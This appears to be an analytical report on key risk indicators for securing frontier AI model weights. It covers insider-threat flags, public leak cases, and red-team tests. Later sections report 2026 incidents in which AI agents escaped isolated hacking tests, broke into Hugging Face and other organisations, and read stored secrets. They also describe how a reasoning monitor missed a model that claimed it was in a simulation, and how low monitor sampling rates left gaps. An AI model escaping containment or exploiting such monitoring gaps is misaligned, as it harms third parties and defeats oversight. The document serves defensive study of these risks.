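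The most convincing reply is that a flag can be useful without proving theft. At 3% precision, a flagged person is still almost 90 times as likely to be the thief as an average employee. If each review takes two hours, reviewing 31 flags takes 62 hours, which is a small burden compared with losing a frontier model. But the reviewer has to look at evidence that the employee does not control. Google's flag on 2 December was correct, and the review failed because it relied on Ding's own explanation. If reviewers recognise only half of the flagged thieves, the whole process catches 45% of thieves.

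A developer can often protect the weights themselves better by blocking their transfer to personal storage. An honest employee whose upload fails can ask for help, and nobody has to judge their motives.

### The cost of false suspicion

If the 1% flag runs once a month and its errors are random, it will wrongly flag about 11% of honest staff at least once a year, or about 340 people at a company of 3,000.

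The errors will probably fall more often on people with family in other countries. Foreign travel, logins from abroad and contact with overseas companies are all plausible signs of espionage, but they are also more common among these people. Suppose that 1,000 of the 3,000 staff were born abroad, and that the software wrongly flags 2% of them but 0.5% of everyone else. The overall rate is still 1%, but 20 of the 30 innocent people flagged were born abroad, though this group makes up only one-third of the workforce. If reviewers examine only the people flagged, any thief they find will be in that group, and the result will seem to confirm the suspicion.

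Ding and Li are both Chinese nationals, but two cases are far too few to support using nationality as an indicator. The judge's ruling on Ding is also a reason not to infer too quickly that the Chinese state is involved in a Chinese business plan. He found that the trial had produced no sign of government ties among the people Ding worked with in China, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

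Broad suspicion can also drive away people a developer needs. For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities after several years of federal investigations into research ties with China. Some 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers. University staff under threat of prosecution are in a different position from employees whose downloads trigger an alert, but AI companies also recruit heavily from abroad.

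Loss of trust can weaken the indicators. A colleague may be the first to notice that someone is never in the office, but is less likely to report it if doing so could ruin an innocent person. People also learn what triggers a flag. Ding's PDFs and Li's alleged renaming are examples of deliberate evasion, but honest staff adapt too, for instance by not declaring a side project that would raise questions. If the number of flags then falls, the only reason may be that the software is detecting less.

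### Figures for a board

The raw number of flags is a poor key risk indicator because it rises when the security team makes its software more sensitive and falls when staff learn to avoid detection. Figures on how the company handles flags and departures can be more useful to directors, and they can be reported without naming employees.

| Aggregate figure | Why it is useful |
|---|---|
| Share of leavers with weight access whose full transfer history someone checked before their last day | xAI's log review came ten days after Li's last day |
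| Age of the oldest transfer to personal storage that nobody has reviewed | It would have reached 17 days at xAI and about 19 months at Google |
| Share of staged thefts that the software flagged and reviewers then recognised | It tests the people as well as the software |
| Wrong flags per 1,000 staff, overall and by group | It shows how much suspicion falls on innocent people, and on whom |

The share of leavers checked is the easiest of the four indicators to define, and a sensible red limit is anything below 100%. Each check has to cover the person's whole time with access, or as much of it as the logs allow. The age of the oldest unreviewed transfer is the closest of the four to a leading indicator, because it can rise well before anyone knows whether a theft has occurred. It depends on complete logs, since it leaves out any transfer that wasn't recorded.

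Staged thefts give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If a company stages 20 thefts and catches 18, the estimated rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. The false-positive rate is easier to estimate because almost everyone flagged is innocent, so there are many cases to count.

Even totals can identify people when the group is small. If 20 employees can read the weights and the quarterly report lists one confirmed flag, a director who knows the team may guess who was flagged. The company can report such figures once a year or combine small teams, and it can have someone outside the security team compile the comparison between groups. It still has to report an urgent case to senior management at once, but as an incident under investigation, and share the person's name only with those who must act on it.

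## Case reports of leaked model weights and the warning signs before them

Ding and Li are not known to have taken weights, but restricted or unreleased weights have leaked, in whole or in part, in at least six other publicly reported cases since 2022. Each case allows a rough check of whether the company could have had any warning from the usual measurements.

### NovelAI: a private repository

NovelAI, a subscription service for generating stories and images run by the American company Anlatan, launched its image generator on 3 October 2022 and suffered a breach three days later. In a takedown notice to the code-hosting site GitHub, Anlatan (2022) said that a user was sharing software whose original was in a private repository the user had no permission to access. It said this was the second time it had caught the user distributing its "model and development code". In another notice, copied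 into a forum thread (*Hugging Face's *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い**), Anlatan referred to "leaked checkpoint" files (a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights).

Presumably only Anlatan's own staff and programs had access, so the number with access was probably small. It remains unclear how the intruder got in and how long Anlatan took to notice. GitHub's record of the notice dates from 30 November, 55 days after the breach, and lists 23 further copies of the offending repository. Anlatan complained that the repositories linked to the leaked software, so deleting them would not have deleted the leaked files. NovelAI later published the weights of its oldest anime model, probably one of the leaked models.

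### LLaMA and Stability AI's models: leaks before or during a limited release

Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers on 24 February 2023. Applicants from universities, government agencies and non-governmental organisations had to accept a non-commercial licence, and CyberScoop reports that Meta approved them case by case. A week later, someone posted a download link for the whole package on the message board 4chan. The newsletter article *Runaway LLaMA* reports that users put copies on GitHub and the model-sharing site Hugging Face while Meta filed takedown requests.

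Meta could have learned of the leak as soon as the link appeared, at most seven days after the first researchers received the files. In June, two US senators asked the company how it had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA and how it was changing its practices given the model's "unrestrained availability" (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, 2023).

In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who was lead author on RAND's 2024 report on weight security, said of the LLaMA leak that Meta had given the model to "pretty much anyone who asked nicely" and had planned to release it openly anyway. As he understood it, one person who had the weights simply published them.

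The chance of at least one leak rises with the number of people with access, as it does for a company's own access list. Meta's recipients did not work for Meta and had less to lose than its employees. If each recipient had a 1% chance of passing on a copy, the chance of at least one leak among 300 recipients would have been 95%.

Stability AI, which makes image generators, had similar leaks. According to the AI Incident Database's *4chanユーザーがセレブポルノのディープフェイクにStable Diffusionを悪用*, its first well-known model, Stable Diffusion, reportedly appeared on 4chan before its official release in August 2022. In 2023, Stability AI gave researchers the weights of SDXL 0.9 and announced an open release for mid-July. Testers and popular creators also had early access, and the files soon appeared on file-sharing sites. Civitai (2023) noted that anyone could download them by 9 July.

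### Miqu: a customer's employee

*Where does Miqu come from?* (Gao, 2024) reports that an anonymous user uploaded a language model called Miqu to Hugging Face around 28 January 2024. The model performed so well that users suspected it came from the French developer Mistral. According to The Decoder, it beat every language model except GPT-4 in one benchmark.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the suspicion on 31 January (the date given by Slashdot) and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer. The file was a compressed and watermarked version of an old model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2. Mensch said the company had distributed it "quite openly", but also that it had made the model to start work with "a few selected customers" (VentureBeat). Few companies may therefore have had the file, but Mistral has not said how many of their employees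 could copy it.

Mistral confirmed the leak within about three days of the upload. The company seemed unconcerned, and Mensch joked that the uploader might consider crediting it. The watermark may have helped Mistral trace the copy, though this isn't clear from Mensch's statement. A developer that gives each recipient a differently marked copy can identify the source of a leak but can't retrieve the file.

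### Fireworks AI: stolen credentials and a supplier's breach

The most recent case is closer to a frontier developer's situation, because the weights belonged to customers who had entrusted them to another company. Fireworks AI, an American start-up that runs models for clients, found on 6 October 2026 that someone was misusing internal credentials. It began notifying customers the next day, and it said in its first statement that it had detected no unauthorised access to their models or datasets.

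*警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) reports that Fireworks disclosed on 10 November that intruders had accessed some customers' datasets, secrets and partial model weights. The company had discovered a first intrusion 35 days earlier. A second began on 24 October, 17 days before the disclosure, when hackers used the previous day's security incident at one of Fireworks' cloud suppliers to break into its development machines. It is unclear which intrusion exposed the weights, or whether anyone copied them.

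The attack appears to be connected to criminals who resell access to AI models. Google's analysts found that this kind of fraud can run up computing bills of $100,000 in a day. A company can notice such a bill even if it missed the break-in. Someone who only wants to copy the weights does not run up such a bill, because they can run the model on their own machines.

### The OpenAI forum breach

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal discussion forum and stole details about the design of the company's technology. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Training data and algorithms also appear to have been safe (ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*).

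OpenAI's executives told staff and the board about the breach in April 2023. They did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no customer or partner data. They also did not inform the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The New York Times made the breach public on 4 July 2024, about 15 months later. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the incident, according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*, so the many articles that followed do not independently confirm its account.

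After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager, sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets (Fortune, 2024). The board could not have got this warning from a count of people with access to the weights, because the breached forum held no weights.

### Readings from the week before

None of these companies has published its security metrics for the period, so the entries below are inferences from how the files or information got out. For Fireworks AI, they refer to the week before the second intrusion. Too little is known about the Stable Diffusion leak to include it.

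| Case | Access count | Detection time | Vulnerability backlog | Insider flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | Probably small and steady | No known incident to measure | Unknown, as is the way in | Probably none |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Rising fast, if it included approved researchers | No known incident to measure | Irrelevant | None, because recipients worked elsewhere |
| SDXL 0.9, 2023 | High, if it included testers and creators | No known incident to measure | Probably irrelevant | Probably none |
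| Miqu, 2024 | Higher than Mistral's own headcount, if it included customers' staff | No known incident to measure | Irrelevant | None at Mistral; unknown at the customer |
| Fireworks AI, 2026 | Probably too high, since the company later removed unneeded privileges | One recent intrusion, with an unknown start date | Unknown, and would omit the supplier's flaws | Possibly raised by the misused credentials |
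| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Unchanged, because the forum gave no access to weights | Unknown | Unknown, as is the way in | Probably none |

The access count is the only one of the four that would probably have given a warning in several cases. For LLaMA, SDXL 0.9 and Miqu, the developer would have had to include outsiders in the count. Even then, Meta would have had little time to react. A count taken every Monday would have produced only one reading, on 27 February, between the start of distribution and the leak that Friday. That reading would not have surprised managers who had just approved the distribution.

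A better indicator for these cases is the number of complete copies of the weights on machines the developer does not monitor. This number rises as soon as the first outside recipient downloads the file, and a limit of zero would require senior approval for each exception. Meta and Mistral would still have exceeded such a limit deliberately, because they planned to share the weights.

Detection time is a misleading metric for these leaks. Meta and Mistral could learn of theirs within days because the files were on public websites. That is far shorter than the 122-day median for espionage in Mandiant's cases, but it was still too late. The four sizes of LLaMA had 118 billion parameters in total, or about 236 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which anyone with a one-gigabit connection could download in about half an hour. A limit on Meta's outbound traffic would not have helped either,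 because Meta was sending the files to approved users.

Fireworks AI is the only case with a clear early warning. The company knew about one intrusion 18 days before the second, and its supplier had an incident the day before the second. A rule could have required Fireworks to replace every credential and disconnect any machine that relied on an affected supplier until someone had checked it. Fireworks began containing the first intrusion at once, which suggests that a prompt response may still be incomplete. A board would learn more from the number of old credentials still working after an intrusion than from the time the team took to declare it contained.

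### Permitted recipients or broken defences

Of the five weight leaks in the table, three probably came through people who had permission to hold the files (LLaMA, SDXL 0.9 and Miqu), and two came through break-ins (NovelAI and Fireworks AI). Mistral is the only developer known to have confirmed that an authorized recipient was responsible. Even if these five cases were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of leaks due to authorized recipients would run from about 15% to 95%.

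Publicly known leaks are far from a random sample of losses, because recipients who publish a model make their own leak visible. Suppose weights were lost 20 times. Recipients caused four of the losses and published the files every time, while intruders caused 16 and published the files twice. The public would know of six leaks, four of them from recipients, although recipients caused only a fifth of the losses.

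How the weights leaked also depended largely on whether the developer intended to share them. Meta and Stability AI were already giving their weights to outsiders, and Mistral had supplied Miqu to customers. NovelAI and Fireworks AI meant to keep their weights private, and intruders had to break in to get them. A frontier developer that gives no outsider a copy has therefore removed the most common route in this small sample, but the two break-ins offer little reassurance about its defences.

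Few frontier developers can avoid relying on outsiders entirely, since many store their weights with cloud providers. Access to use a model can also spread through outsiders. In April 2026, an unauthorised group was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, apparently through a vendor's systems. Anthropic had limited the model to 40 companies, but thousands of their employees probably had access, and a security executive told Fortune (2026) that this made a leak almost inevitable. The group could use the model but is not known to have obtained its weights.

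Companies can also publish secrets by mistake. In March 2026, a default setting made nearly 3,000 internal Anthropic documents public, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a "step change" in reasoning*. Anthropic also released 500,000 lines of source code for its coding tool, Claude Code, through a packaging error (OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms*, 2026). Neither mistake exposed weights, but a similar one could, even if few people had access to them, every known flaw was fixed, and no employee was acting suspiciously. To catch such errors, a developer could plant a dummy weight file and check whether its publishing systems block it.

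### Leaks that never become public

Nevo did not consider the LLaMA and Miqu leaks the kind of theft that concerned him, because the developers had guarded the weights loosely. Several of the leaked models were also built on weights that were already available, including NovelAI's oldest anime model (based on Stable Diffusion) and Miqu (based on Llama 2). These cases therefore provide almost no evidence on whether a short access list or fast detection would stop someone from stealing a heavily guarded frontier model.

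Most of the cases became known because somebody posted the files. A state that stole weights for its own use would have strong reasons to keep them secret. According to Nevo, the suspected Russian state hackers in the SolarWinds case had about 14 months of undetected access to their victims. They were stealing from many organisations at once, which gave defenders more chances to notice than the theft of one file from one developer would. The absence of a confirmed state theft of frontier weights is therefore weak evidence that none has happened.

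A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without taking the weights. In distillation, the competitor collects the model's answers, often through large numbers of accounts, and uses them to train its own model. In September 2026, American security agencies warned that Chinese AI companies were doing this systematically (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). The agencies named six companies and said the targets included Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation does not change any of the four indicators in the table, because it takes no weights and uses the same interface as paying customers.

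## The 2026 incident reports from OpenAI and Anthropic: how long detection took

Most of the companies whose weights leaked published few dates, so their detection times are largely guesswork. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave much fuller accounts of a different kind of incident, in which AI agents or contractors gained access they should not have had. None of these accounts describes a theft of model weights, but they are still the best public evidence of how quickly frontier developers notice unauthorised activity. OpenAI's includes a timeline with many events timed to the minute.

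### Eight weeks at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to look for the answers to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability they were taking. OpenAI had meant to isolate the test from the internet, but the agents got out through the internal package registry that supplied their software. The table follows the timeline in OpenAI's August technical report, with times in UTC.

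| Date | Event | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the registry, and an internal team notices some of this activity | The significance does not reach the leaders responsible for incident response |
| 26 June, 20:15 | Agents obtain administrator rights on the registry | None |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and responders trace the activity to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
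| 5 July, 19:50 | After the registry fails, responders find an unauthorised account and open an incident | OpenAI takes the registry offline, rebuilds it and resumes testing on 7 July |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt registry | None |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and copy data and source code | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion | OpenAI asks the next day, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
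| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises another alert | Staff begin stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI blocks the test and cuts off the agents' network access |

The alert on 19 July came from activity inside OpenAI's systems that had not contributed to the break-in at Hugging Face, so OpenAI discovered its role partly by luck. Hugging Face might have traced the intrusion anyway, because the name of OpenAI's registry had appeared in its investigation.

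### From one day to eleven

These events give very different detection times, depending on where the clock starts and stops.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Time to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Agents obtain administrator rights, 26 June | First alert, 27 June | About one day (4 to 28 hours) |
| Agents first obtain data from Hugging Face's servers, 11 July | Alert, 19 July | 8.3 days |
| Agents obtain administrator rights, 26 June | OpenAI opens an incident, 5 July | 9 days |
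| Agents first obtain data from Hugging Face's servers, 11 July | OpenAI finds the link to its agents, 20 July | 9 to 10 days |
| Agents reach the internet again, 8 July | Alert, 19 July | 11.5 days |

A company could defend any of these figures. The shortest measures how quickly software noticed something unusual, while the nine days to 5 July include the time people took to understand how serious it was. For the break-in, the 8.3-day figure is the most favourable to the company because it counts only up to an alert about something else. If detection means recognising the harmful event, nine to ten days is the fairer figure.

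For model weights, detection time should be measured from when data can first leave. That was 8 July for the rebuilt registry, but the old one had provided a way out since 26 May, 40 days before OpenAI took it offline. At ten megabits per second, a thief using such a route could have copied about 13% of a one-terabyte model in 28 hours and all of it within 11.5 days.

### A fast alert and a failed response

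The alert on 27 June would have looked good on a dashboard of security metrics. It came within 28 hours of the registry's compromise, while the median dwell time in Mandiant's cases was 14 days. OpenAI's own tool raised the alert, and responders correctly identified the source. They also found that the agents were using the registry to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network.

The failure was the later decision to let the run continue. OpenAI does not explain the advice in its report. A likely reason is that scanning a network looks normal during a hacking test, much as Ding's explanation for his upload sounded plausible to Google's investigator. But OpenAI had intended to isolate the test, and the responders had evidence that the isolation was failing. By the company's own standard, that evidence was a warning at the time.

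A response-time metric could miss the failure on 27 June. Staff contained nothing that day, so the alert has no containment time, and an average over contained incidents would exclude it. The next incident would have improved that average, because OpenAI brought a rebuilt registry online about five and a half hours after opening the incident on 5 July. But agents were back on the internet 47 hours later through a different flaw.

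The time from the first related alert to the last containment measure is more informative. It was 23 days, from 27 June to 20 July, not counting the later work of finding and isolating copies of the research model. Stopping the run in June might not have prevented the July break-in, because the agents found a new way out of the rebuilt registry, but it would have given staff a reason to examine how the agents were cooperating before testing resumed.

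Even the final response was slow compared with the agents. In the five and a half hours between the alert on 19 July and the first attempts to stop the runs, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained full control of a server. At Hugging Face, they had gone from running commands on one machine to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. A target of containing intrusions within one working day would be too slow for an intruder this fast.

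### Thirty minutes to decide

OpenAI has since set much shorter targets. It is expanding software that checks models' written reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct, and wants it to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something concerning. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If the paged teams cannot prove within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

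The rule about pausing matters more than the notification target. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, the responders already had an alert and a correct explanation, so faster notification alone would have helped little. The new rule would have required them to show that the alert was false, but the alert was real.

The 30 minutes begin only when the software finds something. If it scans a system once a day, staff could meet the target and still learn of an intrusion more than 24 hours after it began. A board would therefore need to know how much time passed between the event and the pause, and how many alerts staff dismissed within the half hour. A rising number of quick dismissals could mean that the software is raising more false alarms or that tired staff are examining alerts less carefully.

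OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company made the calculation after learning what the attack looked like, so the result does not show how well the monitoring would detect a new method.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several early warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period excludes the observation in May, both early alerts and the final response. The only public account of why staff let the run continue therefore comes from OpenAI.

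### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching records of its own hacking tests for similar cases. It stopped all such tests the same day, after finding records in which a model might have reached the internet, and by the next day it had identified three incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The tests ran in an outside partner's environment, where a configuration error had left internet access open, although the models had been told they had none.

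Anthropic found the three incidents one day after it started searching, roughly three months after the earliest of them occurred in April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything either.

The first search also missed a case because it covered only the 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic thought a model could have had internet access. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found further runs with internet access, including a fourth incident, which had occurred in January. This raised the longest detection time from about three months to between six and eight months. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, 9.2 million of which went to a second stage of review, and found no other case as serious.

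In a September letter to Anthropic, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) argued that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the first three incidents. He asked whether anyone had seen unexpected network traffic before 23 July, whether network logs existed, and who was responsible for reading them. These are the right questions for a board too, because someone reading the logs could have noticed the open connection without understanding what the model was doing.

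Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) largely supports this criticism of the old arrangements. The company monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of records afterwards. It now blocks suspected escapes as they happen and asks its partners to verify before each test that the environment has no unintended internet access. The share of tests with a completed check is an easy control indicator to calculate, and it would be reasonable to rate anything below 100% as red.

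### Ninety minutes after several weeks

Anthropic was slow to detect another incident but contained it quickly. In April 2026, an outsider told the company that contractors at data-labelling vendors were misusing its models. The contractors had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an access key. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but their access had been open for several weeks and had included Claude Mythos Preview for about two of them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody took weights or reached customer data.

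The 90-minute response time was less than 0.5% of the time Mythos Preview was exposed, so a dashboard that showed only response time would omit almost all of the exposure.

This is probably the same incident as the unauthorised use of Mythos that journalists reported in April. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April, describes a small group from a private online forum that had used the model since the day Anthropic announced it. According to Fortune, the announcement came earlier that month, which fits an exposure of about two weeks. The Next Web reported that the group also used a vendor's systems and that someone working for a contractor appeared to be involved. The match is not certain, because Bloomberg described forum users while the later account describes several contractors, and Anthropic does not appear to have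 publicly linked the two. If they are the same, Bloomberg's enquiries may have been the outside tip.

### The share of systems monitored

These incidents suggest two further candidate indicators. The first is monitoring coverage, the share of systems or activity that a company monitors. It is a leading indicator because it can fall before any loss, for example when a team starts a new cluster that sends no logs.

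Coverage needs a precise definition because "monitored" can mean several things. A developer running 1,000 AI workloads might keep logs for 950, scan the logs of 400 after the work has finished, and watch 60 in real time with software that can stop them. It could report coverage of 95%, 40% or 6%. Anthropic could run its searches in July and August because it had kept the records, but keeping them had not alerted anyone.

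The list of systems can also be incomplete. Anthropic reviewed all 141,006 runs on its first list, so its coverage by that count was 100%, but it missed the January incident because the relevant runs were not on the list. Equifax's incomplete inventory was a similar weakness. A board should ask how the company found the systems it counts and how many unlisted ones it has discovered since the last report.

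Anthropic monitored its internal traffic very unevenly. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes one monitor that checked a quarter of the potentially harmful actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models used tools. The blogger thezvi places the hacking-test incidents in the 0.2% group. Anthropic had argued that its monitoring would probably reveal a seriously misbehaving model, but thezvi objected that the company had not noticed these incidents until OpenAI's case prompted it to look.

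A low sampling rate is less of a problem when an attack is long. Suppose the company checks a random 0.2% of exchanges. If ten exchanges would reveal an attack, it has a 2% chance of checking at least one of them, and if 500 would, the chance is 63%. The test runs behind Anthropic's incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so they may have contained many such exchanges. A thief who needs only a few commands to start copying the weights would leave very few to find, which is a good reason to check every action on systems that hold the weights.

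Even with 100% coverage, however, a monitor can check an exchange and fail to recognise an attack. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the records of its incidents, those that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reviewed models' written reasoning afterwards missed the most worrying case, in which Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this.

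OpenAI aims to extend its monitoring to every workload that connects a model to tools. Before the break-in, it had focused on internal coding and given less attention to research. Anthropic expanded its after-the-fact monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agent use. Neither company has published what percentage of all its systems it monitors.

### The share of incidents found by outsiders

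The second candidate is external discovery, the share of known incidents that a company learns about from someone else. This share tends to rise as the company's own monitoring gets worse. It was 34% in Mandiant's 2025 cases.

The share of incidents attributed to outside help depends on what a company counts as help. Of the five incidents, comprising Anthropic's four evaluation incidents and the vendor case, only the vendor case began with a direct tip, so the share is 20%. But Anthropic found three of the others in a search that followed OpenAI's disclosure, and the fourth while preparing records for METR. If outside prompting counts, the share is 100%. OpenAI's case is just as hard to classify. Its own alert began the investigation, but Hugging Face had already found the intrusion. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned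 it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials, which Hugging Face had already done.

A company could avoid the ambiguity by recording whether each discovery came from its own alert, a search prompted by outsiders or a direct report. With only five incidents, reclassifying one changes the share by 20 percentage points, so a board would learn more from a list of the incidents than from the percentage.

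The share also leaves out undetected incidents, and Anthropic's four evaluation incidents would have been among them without its search. A fall in the share is therefore good news only if monitoring coverage has stayed the same or improved.

Outsiders are particularly unlikely to report a theft of weights. Hugging Face noticed the agents because they had broken into its systems, and someone could report the vendor's contractors because other people knew what the contractors were doing. If a thief copies weights directly from a developer's servers to their own, no third party has an intrusion to investigate. Intelligence agencies might learn of the theft and warn the developer, but the warning could arrive long after the copying has finished.

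## Staged attacks: what red-team results show about resistance to theft

A developer can test how well it would detect a theft of its weights by hiring people to attempt one. Unlike incident records, the testers' notes include the steps that the defenders never noticed.

### Kinds of test and results to track

In a penetration test, specialists try to find as many flaws as they can in a named system, usually within a few weeks and with the security team's knowledge. A developer might commission one for the software that approves access to its weights. In a red-team exercise, the testers pursue a goal, such as copying a dummy weight file out of the company. They can take almost any route, and the security team does not know about the test. Adversary emulation is a red-team exercise in which the testers copy the known methods of a particular attacker, such as an espionage group.

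A board needs to know which kind of test produced the results it is reading. A penetration test can find 30 flaws or none without the testers ever trying to reach the weights. Adversary emulation measures defence against documented methods, so a good result is weak evidence of resistance to new ones.

A red-team exercise can produce five figures worth tracking.

| Result | Definition | How it can mislead |
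|---|---|---|
| Goal reached | Whether the team copied the file out, or how far it got | A team that runs out of time at the last barrier counts as a failure |
| Effort | Working days, calendar days and any special help the team had | It falls if the team already knows the network |
| Share of steps detected | Steps the defenders recognised, divided by all steps taken | Late detections count as much as early ones |
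| Time to eviction | Time from first entry until the defenders have closed every way back in | It has no value if nobody evicts the team |
| Repeat findings | Share of the last exercise's weaknesses that still work | A new team may not try them all |

The share of steps detected needs the most careful interpretation. Suppose a red team takes 20 steps and finishes copying the weights at step eight. If the defenders detect only the 12 later steps, their detection rate is 60% even though the theft succeeded. At another company, the defenders detect the team's second step and remove the team at once, which prevents the theft but gives them a detection rate of only 50%.

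### Five months inside a federal agency

One of the most detailed public accounts of a red-team exercise comes from CISA, whose team tested a large US federal agency in 2023 without warning its security staff. The team imitated a state attacker for about five months, then worked with the defenders for three months.

The red team got in by two routes. One was a web server with a known flaw that the agency had left unpatched for three months. Even after the team told its contacts there about the flaw, the agency took more than two weeks to install the fix. The other route was a phishing message to an employee. From that employee's computer, the team found a file of passwords that a former employee had left behind. Two of the privileged accounts the team used had kept the same passwords for more than eight years. The team gained control of the whole Windows network and reached some of the agency's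 most sensitive servers, which had no noticeable extra protection. It then crossed into the networks of partner organisations.

The agency never evicted the red team. After five months, CISA told the security centre about the test, and the centre did not appear to be investigating the intrusion at that point. Yet the agency's software had detected and quarantined several of the team's tools, including the one in the phishing message, so the agency could have reported a detection rate well above zero by counting them. Staff did not always read those alerts, and system administrators spent weeks looking into odd traffic without telling the security centre, while the red team watched them and moved its access elsewhere.

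During the test, a fault in one of the team's tools sent 8 gigabytes of traffic out of the network in a single afternoon, and the agency's tools did not flag it as unusual. At 8 gigabytes a day, a thief could send out one terabyte in 125 days, less than the five months the team went unnoticed.

The agency's defenders were used to catching an internal red team that relied on particular methods, and CISA's team avoided nearly all of their detections by using different ones. This is the finding most relevant to a yearly indicator, because if a developer hires the same testers every year, a rising detection rate may only mean that its staff have learned the testers' habits.

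CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes another exercise, which a critical infrastructure organisation requested. CISA publishes these accounts for their lessons, so readers cannot use them to estimate how often its red teams succeed.

### Tests that regulators require of banks

Financial regulators have made such exercises routine. In the UK's CBEST scheme, approved testers attack the live systems of banks, insurers and other important financial firms, using scenarios based on current intelligence about attackers. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 assessments, in which testers used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. It does not report how many tactics failed or how many teams reached their targets, so these figures do not give a success rate.

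The weaknesses were mostly ordinary, such as unpatched systems, weak or openly stored passwords, and helpdesks that did not check who was calling. Some firms had also tuned their monitoring too poorly to notice data leaving. CBEST had its tenth anniversary in 2024, according to the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST Thematic* (2024), yet a year later the regulators still described some of the gaps as "foundational". The summaries combine different firms, so readers cannot tell whether any one firm had failed to fix an old finding. A developer's board can ask how many old findings remain unfixed at its own company.

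The 2025 summary also includes firms' ratings of their own work on threat intelligence (information about likely attackers). On average, the ratings exceeded the firms' targets in every area. The ratings and the attacks measured different things, but a board that saw only the ratings would have had little reason to worry. The regulators strongly encourage firms to change testers between assessments to keep the tests varied, and will question firms that do not.

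The European Union has a similar framework, TIBER-EU. Its testers attack live systems to reach agreed targets, called "flags", and only the authorities and a small control group at the bank know about the test. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) is meant to standardise these tests while leaving each country some flexibility. EU rules require the most systemically important banks to undergo them (ECB, 2025), at least every three years (Regulation Tomorrow, *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide*). The results for individual banks do not appear to be public. Tests three years apart are also too infrequent to give early warning, since a bank can rebuild much of its network between them.

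### Military systems and security products

The Pentagon's test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), assessed the survivability of 12 systems in fiscal year 2025. Six passed, two passed in part and four failed, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Cyber weaknesses were the main reason for the poor ratings, although survivability also covers physical attack. Over the previous nine years, 40 of 132 systems (30%) had passed. The improvement may be due to chance, because with 12 systems the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate is about 21% to 79%, which includes the earlier 30%.

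DOT&E also grades the tests, which few organisations do. In 2025 it rated 16 of 26 as fully adequate. A recurring problem was that cyber testers were not allowed on some networks. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that GAO found staff cuts since May 2025 have limited the depth and breadth of the office's oversight. Future pass rates may therefore be based on weaker checks.

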